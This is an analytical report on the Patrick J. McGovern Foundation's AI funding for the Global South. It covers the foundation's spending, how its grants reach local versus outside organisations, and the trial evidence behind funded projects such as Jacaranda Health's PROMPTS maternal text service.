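# The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's funding for AI in the Global South

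## What is the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and how does it fund work abroad?

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a charitable foundation in Boston that funds work in artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. It held $1.53 billion in assets at the end of 2024 and spends about $75 million a year. Part of that money supports work in the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Many of the foundation's grant descriptions use "Global Majority" instead.

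A small number of companies in rich countries build most of the AI that the rest of the world uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that this puts governments and individuals in the Global South at a particular power disadvantage, because they consume a technology that others produce. To change its position, a country needs AI capacity, meaning the people, data, computing power, institutions and rules to build, judge and govern AI systems.

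Patrick J. McGovern (1937–2014) founded International Data Group (IDG), the publisher of *Computerworld*, *Macworld* and *PCWorld*. His foundation had almost no assets while he was alive, with net assets of $625 in June 2013, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*. IDG passed to the foundation after his death, and the Chinese group China Oceanwide Holdings bought the company in 2017. In the year to June 2017, the foundation took in $1.15 billion and paid out $217 million. Most of that payout probably went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where McGovern had studied and endowed an institute for brain research. Impala, a commercial database of grants, lists MIT's total from the foundation as $236 million, or 45% of the foundation's giving.

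The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation turned to AI in 2020, when Vilas Dhar, a trustee since the 2017 windfall, became its first president. When it announced his appointment, the foundation promised $60 million to $65 million a year for "technology for good" and described its earlier grants, about $280 million since 2015, as money for neuroscience and information technology. Dhar is a computer scientist and lawyer who had run a public-interest law firm and an incubator for new nonprofits; he later sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. In 2021 the foundation absorbed the Cloudera Foundation, the charity of a data-software company, along with its staff and $9 million endowment. Dhar called the result a "hybrid" of philanthropy and technology company, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Data Science Are Top of Mind*, an article on the merger.

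### How much it spends

The foundation publishes a total and a list of grants each December. The announced figures below come from the foundation's own *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023), *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) and *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* (2025). The last column comes from ProPublica's tax data, which run to 2024.

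| Year | Announced total | Recipients | Charitable disbursements in the tax filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $66.4 million | 148 organisations | $73.7 million |
| 2024 | $73.5 million | 144 organisations | $73.4 million |
| 2025 | $75.8 million | 149 grants | no figure yet |

The $7 million increase between the first two announcements almost certainly reflects a change in what the foundation counted, because its charitable disbursements hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. Grantable's *The Patrick J Mcgovern Foundation Inc*, a summary of the same filings, puts grants alone at $66.2 million in 2024, half a percent less than the year before. So the 2023 announcement appears to cover only grants, while the 2024 figure matches all of the foundation's charitable spending, including work by its own staff. The foundation calls the 2025 total "charitable spend", which can also exceed the sum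 of the listed grants.

The total stays near $75 million because the foundation distributes little more than the law requires. A US private foundation must distribute at least 5% of the market value of its assets each year, according to the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. By Grantable's figures, the McGovern Foundation had to distribute $219.1 million from 2022 to 2024 and distributed $220.8 million. Its budget therefore follows the value of its investments, and expanding its programme in one region means spending less elsewhere unless the trustees decide to exceed the minimum.

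The most quoted number is the foundation's own figure of $500 million in grants over the past decade, which Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) repeats. It is safer to read this as the foundation's giving in general, because the tax filings do not support the claim in some accounts that all of it was for AI. From July 2020, about when Dhar took over, to the end of 2024, charitable disbursements came to $284 million. Adding the announced total for 2025 brings this to about $360 million, overheads included. Reaching $500 million requires counting either promises not yet paid or grants from before the turn to AI, when brain research was a main purpose.

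No list for 2026 had appeared by early December 2026, so 2025 remains the latest full year. The three earlier lists came out between 16 and 20 December. A September 2026 copy of the foundation's grants database, *Our Grants*, has 19 grants dated 2026, worth about $8 million together. This count is clearly incomplete. For example, it lacks the $250,000 grant that the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Grants $250,000 to the NYU Center* announced that month, for guidance on AI in justice systems and pilots with three national governments.

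### How a US foundation can pay a foreign group

American law lets a private foundation send money abroad, but it must be able to show that the money served a charitable purpose. If it cannot, the grant becomes a "taxable expenditure", and the foundation owes an excise tax, as does any manager who knowingly approved the payment. The grant also stops counting towards the 5% that the foundation must distribute.

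Foreign organisations are simplest to fund if they already hold a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognising them as public charities, but few do. For the rest, the foundation can obtain an equivalency determination, in which a lawyer, accountant or other qualified tax practitioner examines the foreign group and advises in writing that it is equivalent to an American public charity. The foundation can generally rely on this advice for two consecutive tax periods, and the grant is then treated much like a domestic one.

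The alternative is expenditure responsibility, under which the foundation oversees how the grant is spent and does not have to assess the group's legal status. According to the IRS's *Grants by private foundations*, the foundation must ensure that the grantee spends the grant only on its stated purpose, obtain full reports on the spending, and report in detail to the IRS. The process may also include an inquiry before the grant and written commitments from the grantee. The Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility* adds that the grantee must keep the money in a separate account. Many funders choose expenditure responsibility because an equivalency determination takes a lot of paperwork at the start, but the reports continue until the grantee has spent all the money, which can take years. Either process is a lot of work for a small organisation with one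 bookkeeper.

The foundation can avoid most of this by using a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers a grant for a project that lacks the necessary legal status. If the sponsor is an American public charity, the grant is legally domestic and the IRS does not require expenditure responsibility.

In 2025 the foundation gave $200,000 for the "AI Commons for the Global South", a capacity-building project, apparently through a fiscal sponsor. The foundation lists the grantee as Aspiration, a nonprofit in San Francisco, so this grant for the Global South appears under a Californian address. Aspiration regularly hosts other people's projects. The MacArthur Foundation's *Aspiration* records grants for two more of them, one on scientific research with communities and one on independent technology research. The McGovern Foundation's database has a separate column for fiscal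 sponsors, but it is empty for the AI Commons because Aspiration itself is listed as the grantee. Aspiration's role as sponsor is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Other entries name a sponsor. MakerGhat, an education group in Mumbai, received $52,500 in 2025 through Mantra4Change US. Some foreign organisations appear without one: the Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet in Brasília ($250,000 in 2025), Fundación Karisma in Bogotá ($200,000 in 2025) and inSupply Health in Nairobi ($500,000 in 2026). The foundation must have used one of the direct routes for these grants, but the database has no column showing which one.

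### What it offers besides money

Most nonprofits cannot hire a data-science team. Dhar argues in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How A.I. Could Solve Humanity's Biggest Problems* (2024) that a foundation can employ one and share it with the groups it funds. The McGovern Foundation's technical staff advise grantees on managing data, testing models, assessing risks and adapting their organisations to the new tools. Its engineers also write software, which the foundation gives away under open licences. The first product helped newsrooms reuse their old investigative reporting, and the second was intended to help other funders check the finances of the groups they support.

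The foundation's data accelerator has served organisations at an earlier stage. Its grants in the 2023 list are small, from $40,000 to $80,000, and pay more for groundwork than for AI itself. Enfold Proactive Health Trust received $40,000 to build a data pipeline and use language processing to study how well India's child protection laws work. Root Capital, which lends to farm businesses, received $80,000 for data governance policies.

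The foundation also runs Fund.AI, a series of meetings for other philanthropies. It says that more than 150 foundations have attended and credits the meetings with "tens of millions" of dollars in new investment for nonprofits that build AI. It doesn't name the investors or the recipients, so readers can't tell how much of that money would have come anyway. If even half of it resulted from the meetings, they may matter as much as a good share of the foundation's own grants.

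### The argument for civic infrastructure

Dhar summarized his reasoning in a February 2026 interview with the Indian newspaper Mint, shortly before an international AI summit in India (Jeelani, *Future of AI is a governance question, not a technology race*). He starts from the premise that AI's effects depend on people's choices, not on the technology itself. For example, an employer can use AI to double what the same staff produce, or to produce the same amount with half the staff.

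If the choice is left to markets, Dhar expects the pursuit of short-term profit to lead companies to replace workers. Technology companies innovate and governments regulate, but he thinks nobody has the job of turning the tools into things a clinic or a school can use. He wants a new layer to do that for public benefit, with its own organisations, applications, computing power and data, which is what he means by AI as civic infrastructure. A society would plan and pay for it over decades, as it does for roads or water. Philanthropy's part is to think 30 years ahead, which companies and elected governments find hard to do.

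Dhar wants communities to help design and oversee this layer. In the 2025 announcement, he calls them co-creators and rejects the idea of them as "downstream consumers of innovation." He has a democratic reason for this and also a practical one, since he thinks nonprofits know the problems of the people they serve far better than a distant software company does.

Dhar's claim about the gap is the strongest part of his argument. A company has little reason to adapt a product for patients or farmers who cannot pay, so somebody else has to cover that cost. His claim about jobs is weaker, at least as he makes it to Mint, where he offers no evidence that displacement will dominate. He is also unclear about scale. Sometimes he asks for a layer that translates commercial AI for public use, which a foundation with $75 million a year can help provide. At other times he asks for a "public AI stack"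 under public investment and ownership, which only governments could afford. The foundation's 2025 grants, which ranged from $50,000 to $1.25 million, fit the more modest proposal.

The foundation does not accept unsolicited proposals, according to Impala, and five trustees govern it, two of them McGovern's children. Communities may well help design a project once it has funding, but they have no formal part in deciding which projects are funded. Although this is normal for a private foundation, it is hard to reconcile with the argument for community participation.

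Dhar disagrees with people who worry mainly about AI as a threat to human survival. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this group was often "very self-interested" and had taken over the public conversation. Even so, in 2023 the foundation gave $1 million towards the AI Safety Fund, a joint effort with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others that focuses on the most advanced models.

India is Dhar's main example of how his argument might work in practice. The country lacks advanced chips and large-scale computing power, and he mentions a partnership with Amrita University to build some computing power locally. The foundation's lists include about $200,000 a year for an Amrita Institute of Advanced Research, with an address in Illinois, for AI in "strategic research", but the stated purpose doesn't include computing power. Dhar thinks the critical shortage is talent. India trains plenty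 of engineers, but private companies have absorbed much of the world's AI talent, and he wants scientists who will commit to public work, including graduates of colleges less famous than the Indian Institutes of Technology.

India does have data, thanks to its size and to government programmes that collect it. It also has digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems, such as those known as India Stack, on which public agencies and businesses can build services. Dhar thinks these resources let India start with whole systems, whereas Americans start with a chatbot on a phone. A patient or farmer would then get a working service without needing to know that it used AI. Dhar also expects trade in both directions, with the United States sending chips to India and India sending back data, models and ideas.

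That may be right for India, but India is an unusually favourable case. A country of ten million people without comparable digital systems has the same shortage of chips and public-minded specialists, and much less bargaining power.

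## How much of the money reaches the Global South, and who receives it?

About a third of the money in the foundation's 2025 grant list, roughly $21 million, went to work in or for the Global South. Organisations based there received about $3 million, or 5% of the whole list. Both figures are estimates made by sorting the grants by hand, because the foundation publishes no regional breakdown. Its announcement mentions work in 13 countries but doesn't name them.

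### Adding up the list

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* (2025) lists 149 grants totaling $63,418,833. This is $12.4 million less than the $75.8 million of "charitable spend" in the same announcement.

The public list for 2024 adds up to $62.2 million, $11.3 million less than the announced total. The 2024 accounts suggest that about $7 million of the difference was spending other than grants, and that the remaining $4 million or so went to grants missing from the list. Most of that $4 million is in three of the largest entries in Grantable's summary of the filing, one for the Boston Foundation and two for Fidelity Charitable, at about $1.1 million each. Fidelity Charitable manages accounts from which donors recommend gifts later, so the final recipients of that money are unknown.

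The 2025 gap is about the same size and very likely has the same causes. If $4 million in unlisted grants all went to the Global South, the regional total would rise by about a fifth, but there is no reason to expect that they all went there.

### Three kinds of recipient

A locally based organisation has its headquarters and leadership in the Global South. A US-registered operator is an American charity whose staff and work are mainly in the Global South. An outside intermediary is an international organisation, or one based in a rich country, that runs a project in or for the region.

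Many outside intermediaries work worldwide, so their grants count here only if the stated purpose names the region or concerns a problem found mainly there, such as malaria or clinics with little equipment. Grants for worldwide tools don't count, which excludes the World Resources Institute's $1 million for a climate data lab. The sorting uses each organisation's known base and main area of work, not its registration papers, so a few may belong in another group.

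| Group | Grants | Total | Share of Global South money | Share of full list | Median grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally based organisations | 13 | $3.2 million | 15% | 5% | $250,000 |
| US-registered operators | 10 | $4.3 million | 20% | 7% | $500,000 |
| Outside intermediaries | 28 | $13.7 million | 64% | 22% | $500,000 |
| All three | 51 | $21.3 million | 100% | 34% | $400,000 |

The 13 locally based organisations come from eight countries:

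| Organisation | Country | 2025 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Escola | Brazil | $400,000 |
| mothers2mothers | South Africa | $400,000 |
| Open Data Charter | Argentina | $320,000 |
| Lawyers Hub | Kenya | $300,000 |
| Bird Story Agency | Kenya | $300,000 |
| Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet (LAPIN) | Brazil | $250,000 |
| DataGénero | Argentina | $250,000 |
| Derechos Digitales | Chile | $250,000 |
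| Fundación Karisma | Colombia | $200,000 |
| Corporación Movilizatorio | Colombia | $200,000 |
| Brain Builders Youth Development Initiative | Nigeria | $150,000 |
| Gender Rights in Tech (GRIT) | South Africa | $150,000 |
| MakerGhat | India | $52,500 |

Among the US-registered operators, Jacaranda Health, Maisha Meds and Digital Green received $600,000 each. Intelehealth, Noora Health and myAgro received $500,000 each, Khushi Baby $400,000 and the School of Leadership, Afghanistan $200,000. Karya, a data-work company's charitable arm, received two grants totaling $433,333.

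The largest grant to an outside intermediary was $1 million to a United Nations (UN) office to plan AI centres. Open Climate Fix, a British group, received $900,000 for work on India's electricity grids. The Thomson Reuters Foundation received $750,000 to work with newsrooms in Latin America and Africa, the World Bank $720,000 for food crisis warnings, and the American health organisation Jhpiego $700,000 for HIV care in Nigeria. The UN office, Open Climate Fix and any two of the five outside organisations with $750,000 grants together received more than all 13 locally based organisations combined.

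### How far the doubtful cases move the result

The main uncertainty is which outside grants to include. Only ten of the 28, worth $4.75 million, have a stated purpose that mentions a place in the Global South or uses a term for the region. The other 18, worth almost $9 million, are counted by inference. They include the World Bank's grant, Room to Read's $750,000 for literacy and the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's $750,000 for mapping. Without those 18, the Global South's share of the list falls from 34% to 19%, and the local share of that smaller total rises from 15% to 26%.

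A broader rule would also count global organisations that do much of their work in poorer countries, such as the Open Contracting Partnership, Generation and Direct Relief. This would add seven grants worth $3.8 million and bring the regional total to about 40% of the list. About a third is a reasonable central estimate, but anything from a fifth to two fifths is defensible.

The local figure also includes four doubtful cases. Granted AI, a grant-search site with a copy of the foundation's database, lists the Africa No Filter Foundation in its entry for Bird Story Agency's grant. The same database copy appears to give a Buenos Aires address for the Open Data Charter, an international body that could equally count as an outside intermediary. The charity mothers2mothers has its head office in Cape Town but also has an American arm. Derechos Digitales works across Latin America from Chile, which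 the World Bank classes as a high-income country. Moving all four out of the local group would reduce its total to about $2 million.

Counting three other grantees as local could instead raise the local total to $3.9 million. Tabiya ($200,000) works on job matching in poorer countries but received its grant through a subsidiary of an American incubator. The QED Foundation's base ($280,000) is unclear. The Amrita Institute of Advanced Research ($200,000) has an Indian parent but is not in the count because its stated purpose names no region. The local share is therefore between about 9% and 18% of the Global South money under the main rule. MakerGhat has an American fiscal sponsor but still counts as local because it is in Mumbai.

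Other funders make this kind of count easier. The Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026), which records a $50,000 grant to a Nairobi group for national coordination on AI, lists the grantee's location and the region served separately. If the McGovern Foundation published both for every grant, it would remove most of the guesswork above.

### Does support last and grow?

No locally based organisation appears in all three of the lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Those that do return usually receive more.

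| Grantee | Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPIN | Local | none | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| DataGénero | Local | none | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Lawyers Hub | Local | none | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| GRIT (formerly Kwanele) | Local | $100,000 | none | $150,000 |
| Jacaranda Health | US-registered | $250,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Intelehealth | US-registered | $250,500 | $450,000 | $500,000 |
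| Maisha Meds | US-registered | none | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Open Climate Fix | Outside | $600,000 | $750,000 | $900,000 |
| Room to Read | Outside | $750,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |

This table makes the foundation's record look better than it is, because it omits groups that no longer appear in the grant lists. Seven locally based organisations appear in the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 2023 list, and only Kwanele had appeared again by 2025. The Science for Africa Foundation in Nairobi received $1.42 million, the largest grant to any local group in the three years, but is not in the later lists. Jembi Health Systems in South Africa ($300,000) and AkiraChix, which trains young women in Kenya ($200,000), also appear only once.

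Of the seven local groups in the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's 2024 list, LAPIN, DataGénero and Lawyers Hub appeared again in 2025. Lahore University of Management Sciences, the African health informatics association HELINA, the Ethiopian coding programme iCog and inSupply Health did not. However, inSupply Health, which received $533,087 in 2024, has one of the grants dated 2026, so a group's absence from one year's list does not necessarily mean its funding has ended. The lists don't give the length of each grant, and some groups may still have been spending earlier money in 2025.

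US-registered operators have had steadier support than locally based organisations. Eight of the nine operators in the 2025 list had also received a grant in 2023 or 2024, compared with four of the 13 local organisations, partly because the foundation took on more local groups in 2025. By the same sorting rule, local organisations received about $2.4 million in 2023, $1.4 million in 2024 and $3.2 million in 2025. Most of the 2023 total was a single grant to Science for Africa, while the 2025 money was spread much more widely. Whether the increase lasts will depend on how many of the nine newcomers get a second grant.

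The difference in grant size is harder to dismiss. The median local grant is half the median for the other two groups, and no local organisation received more than $400,000, which is the median for the entire list. Some of this is sensible, because small groups have small budgets and a funder may not want to provide most of a group's budget. Salaries are also lower in Lagos than in London. But Nova Escola and mothers2mothers are established organisations, and Science for Africa could evidently handle more than $1 million.

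### How big are these sums?

The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the money would help a group of countries with almost no AI capacity start running early projects. This implies spending between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year. The McGovern Foundation's $21 million for the Global South is between 1% and 9% of that.

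The UN proposal covers computing power, data, skills, models and national strategies. It starts with countries that private investors avoid because the returns are too low, where the United Nations considers domestic revenue, philanthropy and aid the most realistic sources of funding. These would mostly be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. None of the foundation's 13 local grantees in 2025 is based in such a country. The foundation reaches some of these countries through organizations based elsewhere, for example with $333,333 for Karya's data work in Ethiopia and $750,000 for The Nature Conservancy's monitoring of fisheries in Pacific island nations.

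A 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent, which would be much larger than the proposed UN fund. But the Secretary-General's report warns that several such announcements don't identify where the money will come from. According to the report, even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from recent announcements. The McGovern Foundation's grants are tiny by comparison, but their sources and recipients are known.

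The McGovern Foundation looks larger when compared with other philanthropies. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the fund's first wave awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, all in the United States. The average grant was about $195,000, somewhat less than a typical McGovern grant to a local group in the Global South, but the money was unrestricted and the OpenAI Foundation held an open call. It has committed a further $50 million for 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the first round of a pooled fund, which is shared among several donors' priorities. The $18 million, including $10 million for an open call, is less than the McGovern Foundation alone spends on the Global South in a year.

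### Does it matter who holds the grant?

The foundation calls communities "co-creators", and a critic could say that it should therefore not send most of its money for the Global South through organisations based elsewhere. The organisation that holds a grant hires the staff, gains the experience and has a track record to show the next funder. In 2024, for example, the University of California, Berkeley received $500,000 to set up a data lab in Togo, while Lahore University of Management Sciences received $100,000 for its own health project. No university based in the Global South appears in the 2025 list.

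*Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (Thiga, 2026) finds that most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies, even though the national strategy aims to make the country a net exporter of AI. Kenya's public research fund did not issue a call for AI proposals until 2025, and foreign funders often offer more than such government schemes can. As a result, researchers may end up working on whatever donors want to fund.

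The reply to the first complaint is that a group's country of registration is a poor guide to who leads its work. Jacaranda Health and Maisha Meds are registered as charities in the United States, but their staff and patients are mainly in Kenya. Registering there also makes it easier to raise money from American foundations, so a locally led group may have good reason to do it.

This reply is right about those two groups, but it applies to only part of the total. If every US-registered operator counts as local, the local share of the $21.3 million rises from 15% to 36%, and outside intermediaries still hold nearly two thirds. Local groups and operators together hold a majority, 61%, only if the 18 inferred grants are also excluded. That count requires a generous definition of "local" and a strict test of which projects concern the Global South. Those assumptions are possible, but most other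 ways of counting support the critic.

Defenders of intermediaries can also argue that they have wider reach. The Thomson Reuters Foundation can work with newsrooms on two continents under one grant, and the World Bank already deals with the governments that respond to food crises. Small local groups would struggle to do either. The grant list isn't enough to test this argument, because it doesn't show how many people each project reaches or how much of an outside grant is spent in the region. If outside bodies spend a quarter of their $13.7 million there, that is slightly more than all the direct grants to local organisations.

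Reach is a weaker reason to choose a Northern intermediary, though, when a Southern one is available. The Science for Africa Foundation runs grant competitions across the continent, and in 2023 the McGovern Foundation gave it $1.42 million for one that funds AI projects. That grant combined wide reach with African management. Because the McGovern Foundation takes no unsolicited proposals, a capable group in Accra or Dhaka that its staff have never met cannot apply, so the foundation has to make the first approach.

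Moving money from Northern to Southern organisations would not solve the separate problem of dependence on foreign donors. A Kenyan laboratory that relies on grants from Boston is as exposed to a funder's change of mind as an American charity working in Nairobi. Longer and unrestricted grants would help, but only domestic funding would end the dependence. The McGovern Foundation is too small to be a main cause of the problem Thiga describes, and most of its grants pay for services, training and policy work, not basic AI research. But its one-off grants leave local groups with the same uncertainty about next year's budget.

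## What do the funded AI projects do, and what have they shown?

In a randomised trial in Kenya, PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers, slightly increased women's knowledge about pregnancy and the share who got the recommended check-ups after birth. It did not clearly make women more likely to seek help for dangerous symptoms, and the trial was too small to measure effects on illness or death. The McGovern Foundation gave Jacaranda Health, which runs PROMPTS, $1.25 million from 2023 to 2025. These grants came after the trial's fieldwork and paid partly for newer AI that the trial did not cover.

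The foundation's other projects include farming advice, speech data, electricity forecasts and court records. Its grant lists show what it intended to fund, not whether the projects worked.

### How PROMPTS answers a message

Jacaranda started by texting appointment reminders to pregnant women. The women texted back with questions, such as whether avocados were safe to eat, and Jacaranda hired nurses to answer them. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), the service once got fewer than 100 questions a day and now gets 15,000. If its 18 nurses answered them all, each would have to handle more than 800 a day.

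A woman usually enrols at her first antenatal visit. The service is free and works on a basic phone. She receives 10 to 40 texts a month during pregnancy, timed to how far along she is, and about 10 a month in the baby's first year. When she sends a question, software identifies its topic and urgency. It answers simple questions automatically and sends the rest to a nurse. At the time of the trial, the software handled about 86% of cases by itself.

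The software now flags about 7% of messages, or about 1,050 a day, as possibly urgent. These skip the AI and go into a special queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and call her. If the nurses work ordinary shifts, only four or five are on duty at any time, so each would get about ten urgent messages an hour on top of the routine questions that the software cannot answer. That looks manageable on average, but probably not at busy times.

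The worst mistake would be to treat an urgent message as routine, because a nurse might never see it. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI policy researcher at Virginia Tech, asked NPR whether anyone would catch such an error, and how quickly. Jacaranda says its staff audit the answers. But the 7% figure includes only what the software flags, so it can't show how much the software misses. To find out, nurses would have to read a random sample of the messages marked routine and count the urgent ones.

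*Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*, an article from IDRC, a Canadian research funder that also supports PROMPTS, describes the case of Veronica Kavindu, who had headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps late in her second pregnancy. PROMPTS advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and visit a health centre if she started bleeding. Someone from the service also phoned her, and IDRC presents the case as a success. However, headaches and swelling late in pregnancy can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a life-threatening condition, and the article doesn't mention any advice to have her blood pressure checked.

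### What the trial found

*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in late 2021. Half of the facilities, chosen at random, offered PROMPTS. About 85% of the women at those facilities reported receiving pregnancy advice by text, compared with 9% at the others. Interviewers phoned the women near the end of pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth, and reached at least 90% of those eligible each time.

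| What women reported | Without PROMPTS | With PROMPTS | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended number of check-ups after birth | 41% | 48% | 7.4 points |
| At least four antenatal visits | 78% | 82% | 3.1 points |
| Always put the newborn to sleep on its back | 3% | 5% | 1.9 points |
| Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | 56% | no clear difference |
| Sought care for their own danger sign after birth | 14% | 16% | 2.1 points |
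| Sought care for a danger sign in the newborn | 22% | 23% | no clear difference |

The researchers also combined related outcomes into six indices. Five improved by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a woman from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile. The sixth, seeking care for danger signs, did not clearly improve. This is the most disappointing result, because getting women to hospital in time is a central purpose of PROMPTS. NPR reports that delays in seeking care contribute to almost a third of maternal deaths in Kenya.

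The evidence is strongest for the gains in knowledge and newborn care. The other three indices became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the women and between the facilities, such as age, schooling and county, so those results are less certain. Such adjustment is normal in a trial with only 40 facilities, and it barely changed the size of the estimates. The evidence that more women made four antenatal visits is weaker still, because the increase was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

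All of these results rely on what women told interviewers. The texts recommended at least four antenatal visits, so some women may have repeated the advice instead of reporting what they did. That explanation fits the antenatal result quite well, because the average number of visits hardly changed. It fits the result for check-ups after birth less well, because none of the texts recommended a number of those.

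PROMPTS is cheap. In the trial paper, Jacaranda estimated that it cost 74 cents per woman. *Jacaranda Health* (2025), a profile by the Mulago Foundation, another of Jacaranda's funders, puts the cost at about $2.50. If the whole effect came from women who enrolled, the higher figure means roughly $26 for each additional woman who got the recommended check-ups after birth, with a plausible range of about $17 to $54 because of uncertainty in the trial result. This would be good value if the check-ups prevented even a small number of serious complications, but the trial could not test whether they did.

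### Why some published claims are too high

In the trial, women offered PROMPTS made 4.73 prenatal visits on average and the others made 4.65, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of women getting the recommended checkups after birth rose by 18%. AI4D, a research partnership that has funded PROMPTS, credits it with a 20% increase in attendance at prenatal checkups. The trial does not support this claim, and AI4D may have confused prenatal checkups with those after birth.

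AI4D also says that PROMPTS doubled the use of family planning after birth. This figure probably comes from an earlier trial of a simpler service, reported in *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior* (Jones, Kimenju and colleagues, 2020). That trial enrolled fewer than 1,000 women at three facilities in one county, all after they had given birth.

The Mulago Foundation makes a more misleading comparison. It reports that 88% of mothers using PROMPTS made at least four antenatal visits in 2025, against 57% of mothers nationally. But women enrol in PROMPTS at clinics, so they are already more likely than average to attend them. In the trial, 78% of women at facilities without PROMPTS made four visits, so most of the 31-point gap is probably not due to the texts.

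Mulago also says that Jacaranda's evidence lags behind the rest of its work and that Jacaranda needs a stronger case on mortality. Mulago cites an internal Jacaranda study that found larger changes in behaviour than the trial did, but a new randomised trial would be much more convincing.

### What the grants added

The McGovern Foundation gave Jacaranda a grant in 2023 to improve PROMPTS and its machine learning. The foundation described the 2024 grant as money for AI infrastructure and for large language models in several languages. The 2025 grant was for expansion across Africa, including platforms for health workers.

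Jacaranda has built its own Swahili model, UlizaLlama, and had posted a version online by November 2023. The news site Context describes a version based on Meta's Llama 3. AI4GH, a research programme on AI and health, describes work to build UlizaLlama into PROMPTS. It also describes algorithms that combine a woman's medical details, surroundings and messages into a risk profile, so that the helpdesk can contact her before she asks for help. The trial's last interviews took place in August 2022, so it can't show whether these tools help.

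The study also can't show how much the earlier AI contributed, because the researchers compared the whole package of scheduled texts, reminders and helpdesk with no package. According to Jacaranda's data, only about three quarters of enrolled women engage with the service, for example by asking questions. The rest get the scheduled texts, which don't need AI. The best argument for the AI is probably that 18 nurses could not answer 15,000 questions a day. Testing whether the newer models improve on the old ones would mean giving the newer models to some women and not others.

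Jacaranda publishes details of its own faults, and *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers* (Williams, 2026) summarises two of them. In Ghana, response times rose from under two seconds to as much as 45 seconds within a month, although nothing appeared to be offline. About 5% of the 27,000 mothers there had no pregnancy status on record, and the system kept retrying those records, which slowed it down for everyone. In 2024, Jacaranda noticed that a few mothers had each sent more than 100 questions in six months. Many were resending the same question because they had waited so long for a nurse, so a high message count can reflect poor service rather than keen use. Jacaranda trained the model on more topics, and waiting times fell.

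PROMPTS has also expanded to parts of Ghana, Tanzania and Nigeria. eHealth Africa (2026) announced a launch in the Nigerian state of Kano, in Hausa and English, with a target of 25,000 mothers. Mulago sees more potential in Nigeria than in Kenya because outcomes for mothers there are far worse. But Smisha Agarwal, a digital health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such services work best where the health system already functions. A text telling a woman to go to hospital does little good if the hospital cannot treat her. The Kenyan results are weak evidence of whether the greater need in Nigeria will outweigh any weakness in its hospitals.

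### Farming advice, language data and electricity

Digital Green runs an AI assistant that advises small farmers on their crops. The organisation received $400,000 in 2024 for tools that help farmers share and use data, and $600,000 in 2025 to make the assistant more accurate and get more farmers to use it. But a farmer can get correct advice and still lack the money for seed or fertiliser, so the results that matter most are harvests and incomes, ideally compared with those of similar farmers who don't have the assistant.

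Better advice does not necessarily lead to better results. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied language-model assistance for health workers in Nigeria. Reviewers preferred the treatment plans written with the model's help, and their judgments alone would have made the tool look successful, but physicians on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The model's help also changed which laboratory tests patients would get, without significantly increasing the number of cases found.

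Karya pays people on low incomes to produce language data. Workers record or check speech and text, and developers use the results to train systems that understand the workers' languages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, while English accounts for about half of all websites, according to Context. Developers of African-language models therefore can't simply collect text from the internet, as developers of English models do.

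The foundation gave Karya $250,000 in 2024 and $333,333 in 2025 to start this work in Ethiopia. It gave another $240,000 in 2024 to connect low-income communities to paid work and training. A further $100,000 in 2025 helped launch the Karya Institute, a research arm that will study digital work and AI in the Global South. Karya could succeed as a data project and still do little about poverty, because a good hourly rate changes a family's finances only if the work lasts. A typical worker's yearly earnings would therefore be a better measure of its effect on poverty.

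Open Climate Fix received $2.25 million over three years, the most of any project described here. It uses machine learning to forecast how much renewable power India's grids will receive. Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, and clouds or a drop in the wind can quickly reduce supply. If operators don't trust the forecast, they keep other power plants running in reserve, often on fossil fuel. A better forecast lets them keep less in reserve.

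The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation first funded a pilot in the state of Rajasthan, then paid for its expansion and for forecasting across India's grids. The growing grants suggest that the foundation was satisfied with the pilot, but its descriptions don't include the forecast error before or after the pilot. A fair test would compare the new forecast with the one operators already used, for the same plants and months, because cloudy seasons are harder to predict than clear ones. Even a much more accurate forecast would cut costs and emissions only if operators acted on it.

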